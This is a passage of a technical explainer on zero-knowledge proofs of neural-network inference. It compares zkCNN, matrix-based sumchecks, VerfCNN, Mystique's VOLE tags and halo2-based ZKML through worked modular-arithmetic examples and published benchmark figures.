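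V(z) = Σ [add(z, x, y) · (V′(x) + V′(y)) + mult(z, x, y) · V′(x) · V′(y)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of gates x and y. The selector add(z, x, y) is 1 if gate z adds the outputs of x and y, and 0 otherwise; mult works the same way for multiplication. Both depend only on the network's architecture, which is public, so the verifier can evaluate them without help.

The clinic receives the list of findings and computes its fingerprint at a random point. A sumcheck on the equation above turns this into a claim about V′ at two random points, u and v. If the prover handled those two claims separately, they would become four claims one layer back, and 65,536 after sixteen layers. To prevent this, the clinic chooses random numbers α and β, and the next sumcheck proves the value of the single sum α · V′(u) + β · V′(v). The clinic and the prover repeat this for every layer until the only remaining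 claims concern the scan and the weights. The clinic has the scan, so it can compute the scan's fingerprint itself.

vCNN commits to the intermediate values wherever a convolution meets a ReLU. A GKR prover doesn't have to, because a claim about one layer turns directly into a claim about the layer before it. Commitments are often the slowest part of a SNARK, and ChainSafe presents their near-absence as the main attraction of GKR. The drawback is that every layer adds its own rounds of messages, so deeper networks have longer proofs.

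Liu, Xie and Zhang considered it impractical to break a large network into individual gates. *zkCNN* therefore keeps the backward chain of claims but uses dedicated sumchecks for convolutions and the other common layers.

### Settling the claim about the weights

At the end of the chain, the clinic needs the value of W at a random point, but it must not see the weights. The provider therefore uses a polynomial commitment. It commits once to the extension of its weights, and can later *open* the commitment at any point the clinic chooses by sending the value there with evidence that it belongs to the committed polynomial. A network with 15 million weights has an extension in 24 variables, and the clinic needs its value at only a few points. Because the commitment is binding, the provider cannot answer with values of a different polynomial, such as the extension of its old weights.

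According to the documentation by TAMUCrypto, the GitHub account that hosts its code, zkCNN uses a polynomial commitment called Hyrax, which needs no trusted setup. Luck and colleagues write that zkCNN is knowledge-sound only with a suitable commitment scheme.

Even a single opened value leaks information. In the example, W(3, 5) = −1 tells the clinic that 8w₀ − 10w₁ − 12w₂ + 15w₃ = −1. Four such equations, from four proofs with different challenges, would normally determine the whole kernel. The polynomials that the prover sends during sumcheck leak similar combinations. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard remedy for each leak. To protect the sumcheck messages, the prover commits to a random polynomial beforehand and adds it to the sum. To protect the final values, the prover adds a random term multiplied by z₁(1 − z₁) · z₂(1 − z₂) · … to each layer's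 extension. That factor is zero whenever all the variables are bits, so the layer's real values stay the same, while the value at a random point looks random.

zkCNN's published design includes zero knowledge, but TAMUCrypto warns that the public code does not fully implement it. A company that put this code into service unchanged could gradually give away the weights it wanted to protect.

The provider can replace the verifier's challenges by hashes, as in the Fiat–Shamir method, although this is unsafe for some GKR circuits.

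### Convolution through the Fourier transform

zkCNN starts from the same observation as vCNN, that a convolution is a product of two polynomials. It then proves the product in the way that software often computes one. A Fourier transform evaluates both polynomials at N special points, a pointwise product multiplies the values at each point, and an inverse transform recovers the coefficients of the result. The special points are the powers of a number ω for which ω^N = 1.

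We can show the steps with just the middle row of the image, (0, 1, 3), and the bottom row of the kernel, (2, 1). Sliding the kernel row along the image row gives 0·2 + 1·1 = 1 and 1·2 + 3·1 = 5. Written as polynomials, with the kernel row reversed, the two rows are X(T) = T + 3T² and K(T) = 1 + 2T. Modulo 97, the square of 22 is −1, so ω = 22 has four distinct powers, 1, 22, −1 and −22.

| Point | 1 | 22 | −1 | −22 |
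|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 19 | 2 | −25 |
| K | 3 | 45 | −1 | −43 |
| Product | 12 | −18 | −2 | 8 |

The inverse transform turns the bottom row into the coefficients 0, 1, 5 and 6, so the product is T + 5T² + 6T³. The outputs 1 and 5 are the coefficients of T and T².

The proof goes through the steps of the computation backwards. A sumcheck for the inverse transform converts the claim about the outputs into a claim about the pointwise products. A second sumcheck converts that into claims about the transformed image and the transformed kernel, and two more convert those into claims about the original image and kernel.

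The pointwise product is a simple sum, much like the four-term example. The transforms look harder. A transform multiplies the list of coefficients c by an N × N matrix F, whose entry in row i and column j is ω^(ij). To prove it at a random point r, the prover runs sumcheck on

a(r) = Σ F(r, j) · cⱼ,

where a is the transformed list and j runs over the N columns. The prover needs F(r, j) for every column, and for an arbitrary matrix it would have to go through all N² entries to find these values. Here the regular pattern of the entries helps. If the bits of the row number i are i₀, i₁, i₂ and so on, starting from the lowest, then ω^(ij) is the product of ω^(i₀j), ω^(2i₁j), ω^(4i₂j) and so on. The extension splits in the same way:

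F(r, j) = Π (1 − rₖ + rₖ · ω^(2ᵏj)), with one factor for each bit k.

As j varies, the factor for k = 0 takes N different values, the factor for k = 1 takes N/2, and the factor for k = 2 takes N/4, because the higher powers of ω repeat sooner. The prover starts with the factor that has two values and ends with the one that has N, doubling the size of its table at each step. The tables contain 2 + 4 + … + N numbers in total, which is less than 2N.

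In the four-point example, let r₁ = 3 for the high bit and r₀ = 5 for the low bit. The high-bit factor is 1 in the even columns and −5 in the odd ones. The low-bit factor is 1, 9, −9 and −17 across the four columns. Multiplying the two factors in each column modulo 97 gives F(r, j) = 1, −45, −9 and −12. The sum of the coefficients 0, 1, 3 and 0, weighted by these values, is −72, which is 25 modulo 97. The fingerprint of the transformed values is 8·4 − 10·19 − 12·2 + 15·(−25) = −557, which is also 25 modulo 97.

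The proof of a transform thus takes a number of steps proportional to N, whereas the fast Fourier transform takes about N · log N, which is why *zkCNN* describes its proof as asymptotically faster than computing the result. The title of ARPA Network's *Demonstrating the Accuracy of an AI Model through Zero-Knowledge Proof* (2025), a company's introduction to the method, describes the proof as "Even Faster Than Direct Computation". This is misleading for a provider, because the prover has to compute the transformed values before it can prove anything about them, so the proof adds to the computation. A direct convolution with a 3 × 3 kernel also needs only nine multiplications of small integers per output and input channel, while every step of the proof uses 256-bit numbers.

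### ReLU and max pooling

Sumcheck handles only additions and multiplications, so comparisons still require splitting values into bits. zkCNN's prover supplies the bits of each value as auxiliary inputs and must commit to them again for every scan, because they depend on the scan. The equations for ReLU are the same as in a constraint system.

In zkCNN, the prover uses sumcheck to prove all the bit checks b(1 − b) = 0 together, instead of proving each as a separate constraint. The verifier chooses a random point, which gives every bit a random weight, and the prover shows that the weighted sum of all the terms b(1 − b) is zero. If even one "bit" is a 2, the sum is almost certainly not zero. A layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 outputs and 26-bit values has about 1.7 million bits, and a sumcheck over all of them takes 21 rounds. The prover still has to produce and commit to every bit, so ReLU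 still takes the provider a lot of computation, even though the clinic has little to check.

Max pooling uses auxiliary bits too. Suppose the block contains 2, 7, 5 and 4, and the prover claims a maximum M = 7. The differences between M and the four values are 5, 0, 2 and 3. Short bit decompositions show that none of them is negative, so M is at least as large as every value. The product of the differences is zero, so M is one of the values. A false maximum of 8 would make the product 6 · 1 · 3 · 4 = 72, and a false maximum of 5 would give a difference of −2, which has no short decomposition.

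### The 2021 results

For the VGG16 with 15 million parameters, the prover took 88.3 seconds to generate a 341-kilobyte proof, which the verifier checked in 59.3 milliseconds. The first preprint of *zkCNN*, from May 2021, reported 163 seconds, 230 kilobytes and 172 milliseconds, and those numbers also circulate.

The original VGG16, built for photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, has about 138 million parameters, most of them in its fully connected layers. The 15-million-parameter version fits the 32 × 32 pictures of CIFAR-10, and TAMUCrypto's larger demonstration also uses CIFAR data. If the clinic's scans are 224 × 224 pixels, each has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture, and the convolutions take correspondingly more work.

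Sanjaya and colleagues reran zkCNN on VGG16 using a server with 192 processor cores, and one proof still took 67 seconds and 9.6 gigabytes of memory, so faster hardware alone doesn't bring the time down to a few seconds.

zkCNN requires less work from the provider than the constraint systems do, but its proof is larger. The proof is 341 kilobytes, nearly 1,800 times as long as a 192-byte Groth16 proof. That is still no larger than many image files, and the extra data hardly matters for a clinic that already uploads scans.

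*zkCNN* also extends the method from proving single predictions to proving a model's accuracy. The provider takes a public set of labelled images and proves how many of them its secret model classifies correctly. Since all the predictions use the same committed weights, one proof can cover the whole set. The final paper reports such a proof for VGG16 on 20 images, while the preprint reported one on 100.

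A score on 20 images is weak evidence of a model's quality. If the model classifies 18 correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Luck and colleagues observe that Liu, Xie and Zhang define security for proofs of inference but not for proofs of accuracy, so it is not fully clear what a proof of accuracy guarantees. The public code also cannot score a real test set without changes, because it accepts only one picture and copies it when the user asks for more.

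### Removing the padding

The Fourier method wastes work on small kernels. The image and the kernel must have transforms of the same length, so the prover pads the kernel with zeros to the size of the image. For a 224 × 224 image, a kernel with nine weights becomes a list of more than 50,000 numbers. A layer with c input channels and d output channels has c · d kernels, and the prover must pad each one.

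Balbás and colleagues avoid this with an older way of writing a convolution. They copy each patch of the image into a row of a matrix and multiply the matrix by the kernel. In the 3 × 3 example, the rows are (1, 2, 0, 1), (2, 0, 1, 3), (0, 1, 2, 1) and (1, 3, 1, 1). Multiplying them by the kernel (1, 0, 2, 1) gives 2, 7, 5 and 4. They then prove the multiplication with Thaler's sumcheck for matrix products, which can sum over all the input channels at once. One sumcheck replaces the chain of transforms, and the kernel keeps its original size.

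The matrix repeats many of the image's pixels, and a cheating prover might give the copies different values. The prover therefore uses a separate "reshape" sumcheck to prove that the pixels were copied correctly from the image into the matrix.

The table compares the two methods for n × n images and m × m kernels. The last two rows give the values of the proving-time formulas for 3 × 3 kernels, counting the border of zeros around the input. These values leave out constant factors, so they are only a rough guide.

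| | Balbás and colleagues | *zkCNN* |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time grows with | c · m² · (n² + d) | c · d · n² |
| Verifying time grows with | log(c · m²) | log²(c · d · n²) |
| 64 channels in and out, 32 × 32 outputs | 0.63 million | 4.7 million |
| 512 channels in and out, 14 × 14 outputs | 3.3 million | 67 million |

The advantage is largest in the deep layers, which have many channels and small images. With a single channel and a large kernel, zkCNN's prover should be faster according to the formulas, and it was in the experiments. But with a single channel and a 4 × 4 kernel, the matrix method was five times faster. It took 98 milliseconds on one processor core for a 256 × 256 image, and its proofs were about eight times shorter.

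These timings cover only the sumcheck for the convolution and exclude the reshaping, which Balbás and colleagues expect to add very little, and the polynomial commitment, which adds a lot. For the same 256 × 256 image, committing took 191 milliseconds and opening the commitment took another 400. In zkCNN, sumchecks take about two thirds of the proving time and commitments take the rest, so making only the sumchecks five times faster would roughly halve the total. Balbás and colleagues' timings for VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16, also exclude the activation layers.

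*Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of the matrix method's gain over zkCNN on a whole network. When proving VGG16 on batches of 64 inputs, the paper's system was 2.3 times faster than zkCNN and took 30% longer than the matrix method, which implies that the matrix method was about three times faster than zkCNN.

### VerfCNN and other successors

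The matrix method still repeats each pixel up to m² times, or up to nine times for a 3 × 3 kernel. *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Qu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) removes this factor too. Its prover's work on a convolution grows only with the size of the input and output. The layer with 64 channels and 32 × 32 outputs has about 140,000 input and output numbers in total, compared with the 630,000 steps in the table. A prover could hardly do better, since it has to read the input and output at least once.

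VerfCNN proves VGG-16 in 12.6 seconds, 6.7 times faster than zkCNN. Qu and colleagues say this is about ten times as long as running the network on an ordinary processor without a proof, whereas general-purpose proof systems typically take more than a thousand times as long. The tenfold ratio implies that the plain run took about 1.3 seconds. But the small VGG16 needs only about 0.3 billion multiplications for a 32 × 32 picture, which optimised software finishes in a fraction of a second. If VerfCNN was tested on pictures of that size, the ratio would be much larger for a provider with well-optimised software. Polyhedra, a company that sells proof software, reports a faster proof, at about 2.2 seconds on one processor core for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

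The prover can also save time by spreading the work over more processors. In a single GKR proof with hashed challenges, each challenge depends on all the earlier messages, so the prover must finish each layer in the chain before starting the next. Sanjaya and colleagues cut the network into blocks of layers and prove the blocks in parallel. The prover commits to the values at each boundary, which ensures that one block's output is the next block's input. GKR had removed such intermediate commitments, but bringing back these few adds only about 1% to the proving work. With five blocks, the VGG16 proof took 20.6 seconds instead of 67 on the same 192 cores. The proof tripled in size to about one megabyte, and memory use rose from 9.6 to 17 gigabytes.

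zkCNN and the matrix method hide the weights but reveal the architecture, including the number of layers and the size of every kernel. A provider may regard those as trade secrets too. Guo and colleagues let the provider commit to the architecture as well and prove that it is a valid one. On the batches of 64 VGG16 inputs, the extra secrecy accounts for the 30% by which their prover was slower than the matrix method.

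## How does Mystique prove large networks to one user at a time?

vCNN, ZEN and zkCNN can each turn a proof into a file that anyone may check. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Mystique*, gave up that property and managed to prove answers from networks with more than 100 layers. In their system, the company and the clinic exchange messages throughout the proof, and the clinic checks what it receives against random numbers that it alone knows.

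### Tags

Every secret value x in the computation, whether a weight or an intermediate result, carries a tag

m = k + Δ · x.

The company holds x and m. The clinic holds k and Δ, with a fresh random k for each value and a single Δ for all of them.

If we work modulo 97 again, with Δ = 20 and k = 35, the tag of x = 7 is 35 + 20 × 7 = 175, which is 78 modulo 97. If the company later has to reveal x, it sends 7 and 78, and the clinic checks them against its own Δ and k. To pass off 8 as the original value, the company would need the tag 35 + 20 × 8 = 195 ≡ 1, which is the old tag plus Δ, and it doesn't know Δ. Any false pair it sends fits only one of the 97 possible values of Δ. Mystique uses the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, so a guess succeeds about once in two billion billion attempts. A tagged value is therefore a kind of commitment, and it hides x because k and Δ are random and independent of x.

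The two sides create the tags with the vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE) protocol, which gives the company random values with tags and the clinic the matching keys. Suppose the company receives r = 50 with the tag 78, and the clinic receives the key 48. To turn r into x = 7, the company sends the difference, −43, which reveals nothing about x because r is random. The clinic changes its key to 48 + 20 · 43 = 908 ≡ 35, and the tag stays the same. Weng (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Efficient and Scalable Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, a doctoral thesis that includes Mystique, reports that VOLE takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per value.

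The company can prove an addition without either side sending anything. Let y = 5 have the key 10 and the tag 13. The company adds its two tags and gets 91, and the clinic adds its two keys and gets 45. Since 45 + 20 · 12 = 285 ≡ 91, 91 is a valid tag for the sum 12. Multiplying by a public number works the same way.

Multiplying two secret values takes more. Mystique uses a method from Yang, Sarkar and colleagues, in *QuickSilver*, in which the company first tags the product z, at a cost of one field element of communication. Replacing each key by m − Δ · x then gives

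k_x · k_y + Δ · k_z = m_x · m_y + Δ · (m_z − x · m_y − y · m_x) + Δ² · (xy − z).

The clinic can compute the left side. If z is xy, the last term disappears, and the company knows everything on the right except Δ. In the example, let z = 35 have the key 60 and the tag 81. The clinic gets 350 + 1,200 ≡ 95. The company's two coefficients are 44 and −12, and 44 − 12 · 20 = −196 ≡ 95. If z is not xy, the Δ² term remains. A quadratic equation has at most two solutions, so the company passes the check for at most two of the 97 values of Δ.

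The clinic can check millions of these equations together. It sends one random number, and both sides weight the equations by powers of that number and add them up. The company then sends the two combined coefficients, hidden by random masks. QuickSilver handled 4.8 million multiplications a second on a single processor thread. Both sides can discard a tag or key once no later step needs it, which keeps memory use low.

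### Moving between kinds of numbers

Mystique proves the convolutions and fully connected layers modulo p. ReLU and max pooling need comparisons, so it runs them as Boolean circuits, whose tagged values are single bits. In these circuits XOR, like addition modulo p, requires no communication, and only AND requires it.

At the boundary, the company has to show that the tagged bits and the tagged number represent the same value. It uses a random number r that is tagged both as a number and as bits. To convert x = 7 to bits with r = 50, the company reveals x − r = −43, which is 54 modulo 97. A Boolean circuit then adds 54 to the tagged bits of r, gets 104, subtracts 97, and returns the tagged bits of 7. To convert bits back to a number, the circuit adds r to the bits, the company reveals the sum, and both sides subtract the tagged number r from it.

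A cheating company could prepare an r whose bits don't match its value. To catch this, the parties make about three times as many of these numbers as they need. The company opens a few that the clinic picks at random, and the clinic shuffles the spares and the numbers the parties will use into groups of three. Within each group, the parties add the numbers in both forms and compare the results. A bad number goes undetected only if its whole group is bad. For a million conversions, opening two numbers keeps the risk below 2⁻⁴⁰.

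Another conversion connects fixed-point and floating-point numbers. Fixed-point numbers are integers with a common scale. With twelve binary places, 0.3 becomes 1,229, but 0.0001 becomes 0. Floating-point numbers store the leading digits and an exponent separately, so they stay precise when they are very small or very large. Matrix products work well in fixed point. Division, square roots and exponentials lose accuracy there, and two common kinds of layer need them. Softmax turns the final scores into probabilities, and batch normalisation rescales each value x to

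γ · (x − μ) / √σ + β,

where μ is a mean, σ a variance, and γ and β are trained weights. Mystique converts to floating point for such functions and then back, at about 46 microseconds each way.

### From the published commitment to one clinic's tags

The weights need their own conversion from a public commitment to tags, because the commitment is the same for everyone but the tags depend on one clinic's keys.

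The company splits its weights into blocks and adds a mask to each block, which it computes from a secret key. It publishes a hash of the key and a combined hash of all the masked blocks, 64 bytes in total. When a clinic signs up, the company sends it the masked blocks, and the clinic checks them against their published hash. The company then tags the bits of its secret key and proves that they hash to the published value for the key. Inside the proof, the two sides compute the masks from the tagged key and subtract them from the blocks, which leaves the committed weights, tagged for this clinic.

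Mystique computes the masks with LowMC, a cipher designed to use few AND operations. An eight-byte block takes 55 microseconds, about a seventh of the time for a commitment built on the standard hash SHA-256. As a side effect, every clinic ends up with an encrypted copy of the model, so a leak of the single encryption key would expose the weights to all of them.

### A cheaper check for matrix products

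The company doesn't need to prove the reshaping separately when it rewrites a convolution as a matrix product, because the clinic can copy its keys in the same pattern the company uses to copy the pixels.

Multiplying two n × n matrices directly takes n³ secret multiplications. *Mystique* brings this down with random vectors, much as in Freivalds's test. The company tags the claimed product C of A and B, and only then does the clinic send random vectors u and v. If C = A · B, then

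(uA) · (Bv) = uCv.

Since u and v are public, both sides can compute tags and keys for uA, Bv and uCv by additions that need no communication. Only the product of uA and Bv needs secret multiplications, and it takes n of them. For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and B rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), so that C has rows (4, 7) and (1, 3). With u = (3, 5) and v = (2, 1), uA is (3, 11) and Bv is (5, 5). Their product is 15 + 55 = 70, and uCv is also 70. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) likewise describes the number of secret multiplications as sublinear in the size of the matrix.

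For n = 1,024, the proof needs about a thousand secret multiplications instead of a billion. It took 1.4 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for the method in *QuickSilver*. Most of the 1.4 seconds goes into computing the matrix product itself.

### The ResNet experiments

Weng and colleagues built these parts into Rosetta, a privacy framework based on the machine-learning library TensorFlow. They tested them on two image classifiers, ResNet-50, which has 50 layers and 23.5 million weights, and ResNet-101, which has 101 layers and 42.5 million weights. The prover and the verifier each ran on a rented Amazon machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. The table gives the time and communication for one CIFAR-10 picture over a 200-megabit connection.

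| Secret from the verifier | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 336 s, 1.27 GB | 541 s, 1.98 GB |
| Weights and image | 333 s, 1.27 GB | 535 s, 1.98 GB |
| Image | 158 s, 0.53 GB | 262 s, 0.99 GB |

The top row covers the clinic's case, since the clinic knows its own scan. A "secret image" is one that the prover knows and the verifier doesn't, so this option would not hide the clinic's scans from the company. A researcher could use it to prove that a public model gives different answers for two nearly identical pictures without showing the pictures, which took 524 seconds for ResNet-101. The architecture stays public in every row, as it does with zkCNN. Guo and colleagues note that this includes ResNet's residual connections, which are shortcuts between layers.

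These times exclude the conversion from the public commitment, which took 646 seconds for ResNet-50 and 1,169 seconds for ResNet-101. With the conversion, one ResNet-101 answer takes the 28 minutes that *Mystique* reports. Its abstract describes the image in this run as private and the thesis describes it as public, but the table shows that whether the image is private hardly affects the time. The clinic needs the conversion only once per model, so over 100 scans the average would fall to just over nine minutes.

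On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, the proved version of each network differed in accuracy from the ordinary one by 0.02 percentage points, or two pictures. The two versions also gave similar probabilities, which matters to a clinic that reads the scores as well as the top finding.

### Replacing bits with small tables

The non-linear functions take about eight of the nine minutes, or more than 80% of the ResNet-101 runtime, according to Hao, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning*. Weng's measurements put batch normalisation alone at around 70%. After training, μ and σ are normally fixed, so a provider can avoid part of this work by merging the normalisation into the weights of the preceding convolution before committing to them.

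Hao and colleagues blame the conversion to bits and the Boolean circuits that follow, in which one division or square root can take thousands of AND gates. They instead keep the numbers modulo p and look up the results in public tables. A single table with a row for every 61-bit input would be too long, so they split each number into digits of at most 12 bits. A table for one digit needs at most 4,096 rows.

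ReLU, for example, depends on whether x is negative. Modulo 97, the numbers from 49 to 96 represent negative values, so the proof has to compare x with 49. In decimal digits, 7 is 07, which is positive because 0 is below 4, and −3 is 94, which is negative because 9 is above 4. The second digit matters only when the first is 4. One lookup per digit gives "smaller", "equal" or "larger", and a final lookup combines the results.

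The company could also cheat in its choice of digits. It could write 2 as 99, because 99 − 97 = 2, and ReLU would then treat a positive number as negative. The protocol therefore needs a further proof that the digits form a number below p.

To prove the lookups, the parties treat the table as a memory and keep one list of writes and one of reads. At the start, they write every row with version number 0. Each lookup reads a row at its current version and writes it back with the version raised by one. At the end, they read every row once more. If every lookup used a row from the table, the two lists contain the same entries in a different order. An invented row makes the lists differ, because its first read has no earlier write to match. Comparing the lists takes about two multiplications per lookup when there are many lookups. Hao and colleagues also tried Caulk, a lookup argument from the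 SNARK literature, which took 177 milliseconds per lookup, while their own method took 0.069 milliseconds.

For 100,000 ReLUs, the time fell from 194 seconds with Mystique's method to 1.9 seconds. Across all the functions tested, the speed-up ranged from 50 times for normalisation to 179 times for softmax. The new method is slightly less accurate because it stays in fixed point.

Hao and colleagues timed the functions separately, so we can only estimate the gain for a whole network. If the eight minutes shrank fifty-fold, to about ten seconds, and the other minute of work stayed the same, a ResNet-101 proof would take around 70 seconds, seven or eight times faster than before. The 1,169-second conversion of the weights would then make up over 90% of the time for a new clinic's first proof.

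### Why the proof convinces nobody else

Suppose the clinic suspects an error and takes its records to court. It can show that the value 7 and the tag 78 match its own numbers, 35 and 20. But anyone who knows 35 and 20 can work out that the value 8 needs the tag 1. The clinic could have written the whole record itself, so the record proves nothing to the court. Cryptographers call a proof that convinces only its intended verifier a designated-verifier proof.

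Publishing Δ doesn't help. If the company learns Δ before the proof ends, it can forge any tag, and if the clinic reveals Δ afterwards, the record is no harder to fake. If the company digitally signed each answer, the clinic could prove what the company told it, but not which weights produced the answer. The court could also act as verifier and have the company prove the same answer again, if the company cooperates and still has the weights.

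Two clinics each have their own Δ and keys, and nothing in one clinic's session refers to the other's. If the company skipped the conversion from the public commitment, it could tag the retrained weights for one clinic and the old weights for the other, and both would accept. The conversion prevents this as long as both clinics see the same published hashes. The 541-second proof alone shows only that some network of the right shape gave the answer, so the 28-minute figure is more relevant to a clinic that wants to know which model it is using.

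The company has to repeat the conversion for every user and every new version. With 500 clinics and a model the size of ResNet-101, each retraining would take the company about 160 hours of computing, and the clinics about the same in total.

### Comparison with SNARKs

A SNARK prover usually has to hold the whole computation in memory. Yang and colleagues needed 1 gigabyte of memory to prove a product of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, while the best earlier implementation needed 148. Weng writes that for large statements SNARKs usually require servers with hundreds of gigabytes of memory, while tag-based proofs run on laptops. The difference is smaller for small pictures, as the figures for zkCNN show. The networks in the table differ, so the two systems' times can't be compared directly.

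| | Mystique, ResNet-101 | zkCNN, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 42.5 million | 15 million |
| Prover's memory | 12 GB | 9.6 GB |
| Data sent per answer | 1.98 GB | 341 KB |
| User's time per answer | 9 minutes, online | 59 milliseconds, at any time |
| Who can check the proof | the user who took part | anyone, if hashes replace the challenges |

The clinic's machine must work through the network alongside the company's, because it has to compute a key for every tag. In QuickSilver, the company can replace the clinic's random number with a hash and send the main part of the proof in a single message. The two sides still need a live session beforehand to set up the keys, and the proof convinces only the clinic that holds them.

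Weng's thesis also presents AntMan, a protocol that reduces communication when the same circuit runs on many inputs, such as 64 scans through one network. With 64 inputs, it sends about a fifth of a field element per multiplication instead of one, and with 2,048 inputs it reduces communication by a factor of 164. But larger batches need more memory: for a circuit with about two million multiplications, memory use rose from 0.4 gigabytes to 0.9 with 64 inputs and to 6 with 1,024. A clinic on a fast connection would gain little, since sending 1.98 gigabytes at 200 megabits per second takes only about 80 of the 541 seconds.

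*ZKTorch* (2025), which presents a more recent proof system, divides earlier provers into two kinds. Some, including general-purpose SNARKs, compile the model into a low-level circuit, which is too slow for today's large models. Others rely on a protocol for one class of models, which is hard to adapt when designs change. Mystique's conversions are reusable, so a provider that adds a new kind of layer can often build the layer's proof from them.

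Yang and colleagues recommend tag-based proofs for large statements with few verifiers, and public proofs for medium-sized statements that many people want to check. Tag-based proofs would suit a hospital group that audits a few scans a month, but not a public service. With Mystique, proving a thousand ResNet-101 answers would take two terabytes of traffic and more than six days, even after every user had converted the weights.

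## How large a model can be proved, and at what cost?

zkCNN's and Mystique's published timings are for the tiny 32 × 32 pictures of CIFAR-10. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, is a more realistic test, and networks usually read its photographs at around 224 × 224 pixels. In 2022 Kang and colleagues published the first SNARK for an ImageNet classifier. They didn't design a new protocol for convolutions. They took halo2, a general-purpose proof system developed for the cryptocurrency Zcash, and worked on expressing the network efficiently in its format.

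### A grid of cells

Halo2 arranges all the values of a computation in a grid, where each cell holds an element of a 254-bit field. A *custom gate* is a polynomial equation between the cells of a row, and a selector column of zeros and ones switches it on or off for each row. A *copy constraint* forces two cells to be equal, so one layer's output can become the next layer's input. A *lookup* forces some cells in a row to match a row of a fixed table.

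A rank-1 constraint has room for only one multiplication of secret values, but a custom gate can hold a whole dot product. Kang and colleagues' main gate is

c = Σ (xⱼ − z) · wⱼ, with j running from 1 to N,

where the xⱼ are 8-bit inputs, z is their zero point and the wⱼ are weights. The length N is the same in every row. The prover fills up shorter dot products with zero weights and splits longer ones over several rows, then adds the partial sums with a second gate.

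The result c must still go through rescaling and ReLU, which Kang and colleagues combine into one function:

y = clip(⌊c · a/b⌋, 0, 255).

Clipping at 0 does the work of ReLU, and clipping at 255 makes the output fit into eight bits. A custom gate handles the division by b, and a lookup checks the clipped result. With N = 2, z = 128 and a/b = 1/8, a row could look like this:

| x₁ | x₂ | w₁ | w₂ | c | c/8, rounded down | y |
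|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 | 120 | 7 | −3 | 94 | 11 | 11 |

The sum is 10 · 7 + (−8) · (−3) = 94. The lookup table contains the pair (11, 11), along with pairs such as (−5, 0) and (300, 255). One lookup replaces the about 27 constraints that a bit decomposition would need for a 26-bit value.

Kang and colleagues use the same b in every layer so that the whole network needs only one table instead of one per layer. In a later version of the paper, they write that sharing tables can lower accuracy by as little as 0.1% while more than halving the computation. They also merge batch normalisation into the convolution weights and return the raw scores to avoid softmax.

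### How a lookup argument works

The prover has to show that thousands of secret values occur in a public table, without revealing which entry each one matches. Take a table with the entries 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a layer that looks up 3, 5, 3 and 3. Halo2's prover sorts the lookups into 3, 3, 3, 5 and rearranges the table into 3, 4, 6, 5, so that the first 3 and the 5 are each beside the matching table entry. The proof then needs only one rule for every row, that the lookup equals either the table entry beside it or the lookup above it. A false value such as 9 would break the rule at its first appearance, because the table has no 9 to put beside it.

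The prover must also show that it only rearranged the columns and didn't change their entries. The verifier picks a random γ, and the prover adds γ to each entry and multiplies the results. The product (γ + 3)(γ + 5)(γ + 3)(γ + 3) is the same in any order, but lists that differ in more than order almost certainly give different products. If the entries are pairs, such as (11, 11), the prover first combines each pair into one number using another random challenge θ, which gives 11 + θ · 11 in this case.

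A lookup table for every 16-bit input takes up 65,536 rows, however few of them the network uses. In *ZKML*, Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) consider a grid of about a million rows that is already almost full of arithmetic. Splitting the number into bits with the existing gates is the most efficient way to add a single 16-bit ReLU, but a table may be better for 262,144 ReLUs. *NanoZK* (2026) is a system that proves language models one layer at a time. When the width of a fully connected block grew from 64 to 512, its measured proving time rose only from 4.8 to 6.0 seconds, because most of the work went into the lookup table.

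### The MobileNet results

Kang and colleagues tested their circuits on MobileNet v2, a family of small networks designed for phones. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the five that the network scores highest. The first version of the paper used an Amazon server with 128 processor threads. The later version, submitted to a 2024 conference, has better figures, shown after the arrows.

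| Image size | Top-5 accuracy | Proving time | Verifying time | Proof size (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 × 96 | 59.1% | 163 s → 92 s | 0.74 s → 0.23 s | 6,528 → 5,984 |
| 224 × 224 | 75.7% | 1,531 s → 832 s | 6.32 s → 2.32 s | 7,552 → 7,008 |
| 192 × 192 | 79.2% | 2,457 s → 851 s | 10.27 s → 3.23 s | 5,952 → 5,408 |

The most accurate network has the smallest proof and doesn't use the largest images. Its layers have more channels than those of the other networks.

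Kang and colleagues concluded that earlier systems would take at least ten times as long on the smallest of these networks. They couldn't reproduce any of the earlier work, so they estimated a lower bound of 1,597 seconds for zkCNN by scaling up its published time. That bound looks too high. By Chen and colleagues' count, even a full-size MobileNet v2 for 224 × 224 images needs slightly fewer operations than the VGG16 that zkCNN proved in 88.3 seconds. Scaling by the number of operations would therefore put zkCNN's time for the smallest MobileNet well under 88.3 seconds, compared with the 163 seconds that Kang and colleagues needed.

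At the paper's cloud prices, a proof for the smallest network costs about 17 cents, or 11 cents in the later version. For comparison, the paper says Google charges 0.15 cents to label an image.

### What it costs to change the weights

Kang and colleagues found that the setup depends on a network's architecture and not on its weights, which matters more than the timings to a provider that retrains its model. The setup took between 94 and 1,341 seconds for the three networks in the original experiments, but the provider has to do it only once for each architecture. When the clinic's provider replaces the old weights in March, it can keep the same setup and the clinic can keep the same verification key, as long as the layers stay the same.

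The second concerns the link between the proof and the published commitment. The timings in the table are for proofs that cover only the network's computation, which show that *some* weights give the answer. To show that these are the committed weights, the proof must also recompute their hash and compare it with the published one. Kang and colleagues used Poseidon, a hash function designed for finite-field arithmetic, but hashing the weights still added about as much proving time as the inference itself. A proof that the clinic can connect to a particular model version therefore takes roughly twice as long. The provider must repeat this work for every answer, not just once per version, because each proof has to contain the hash computation.

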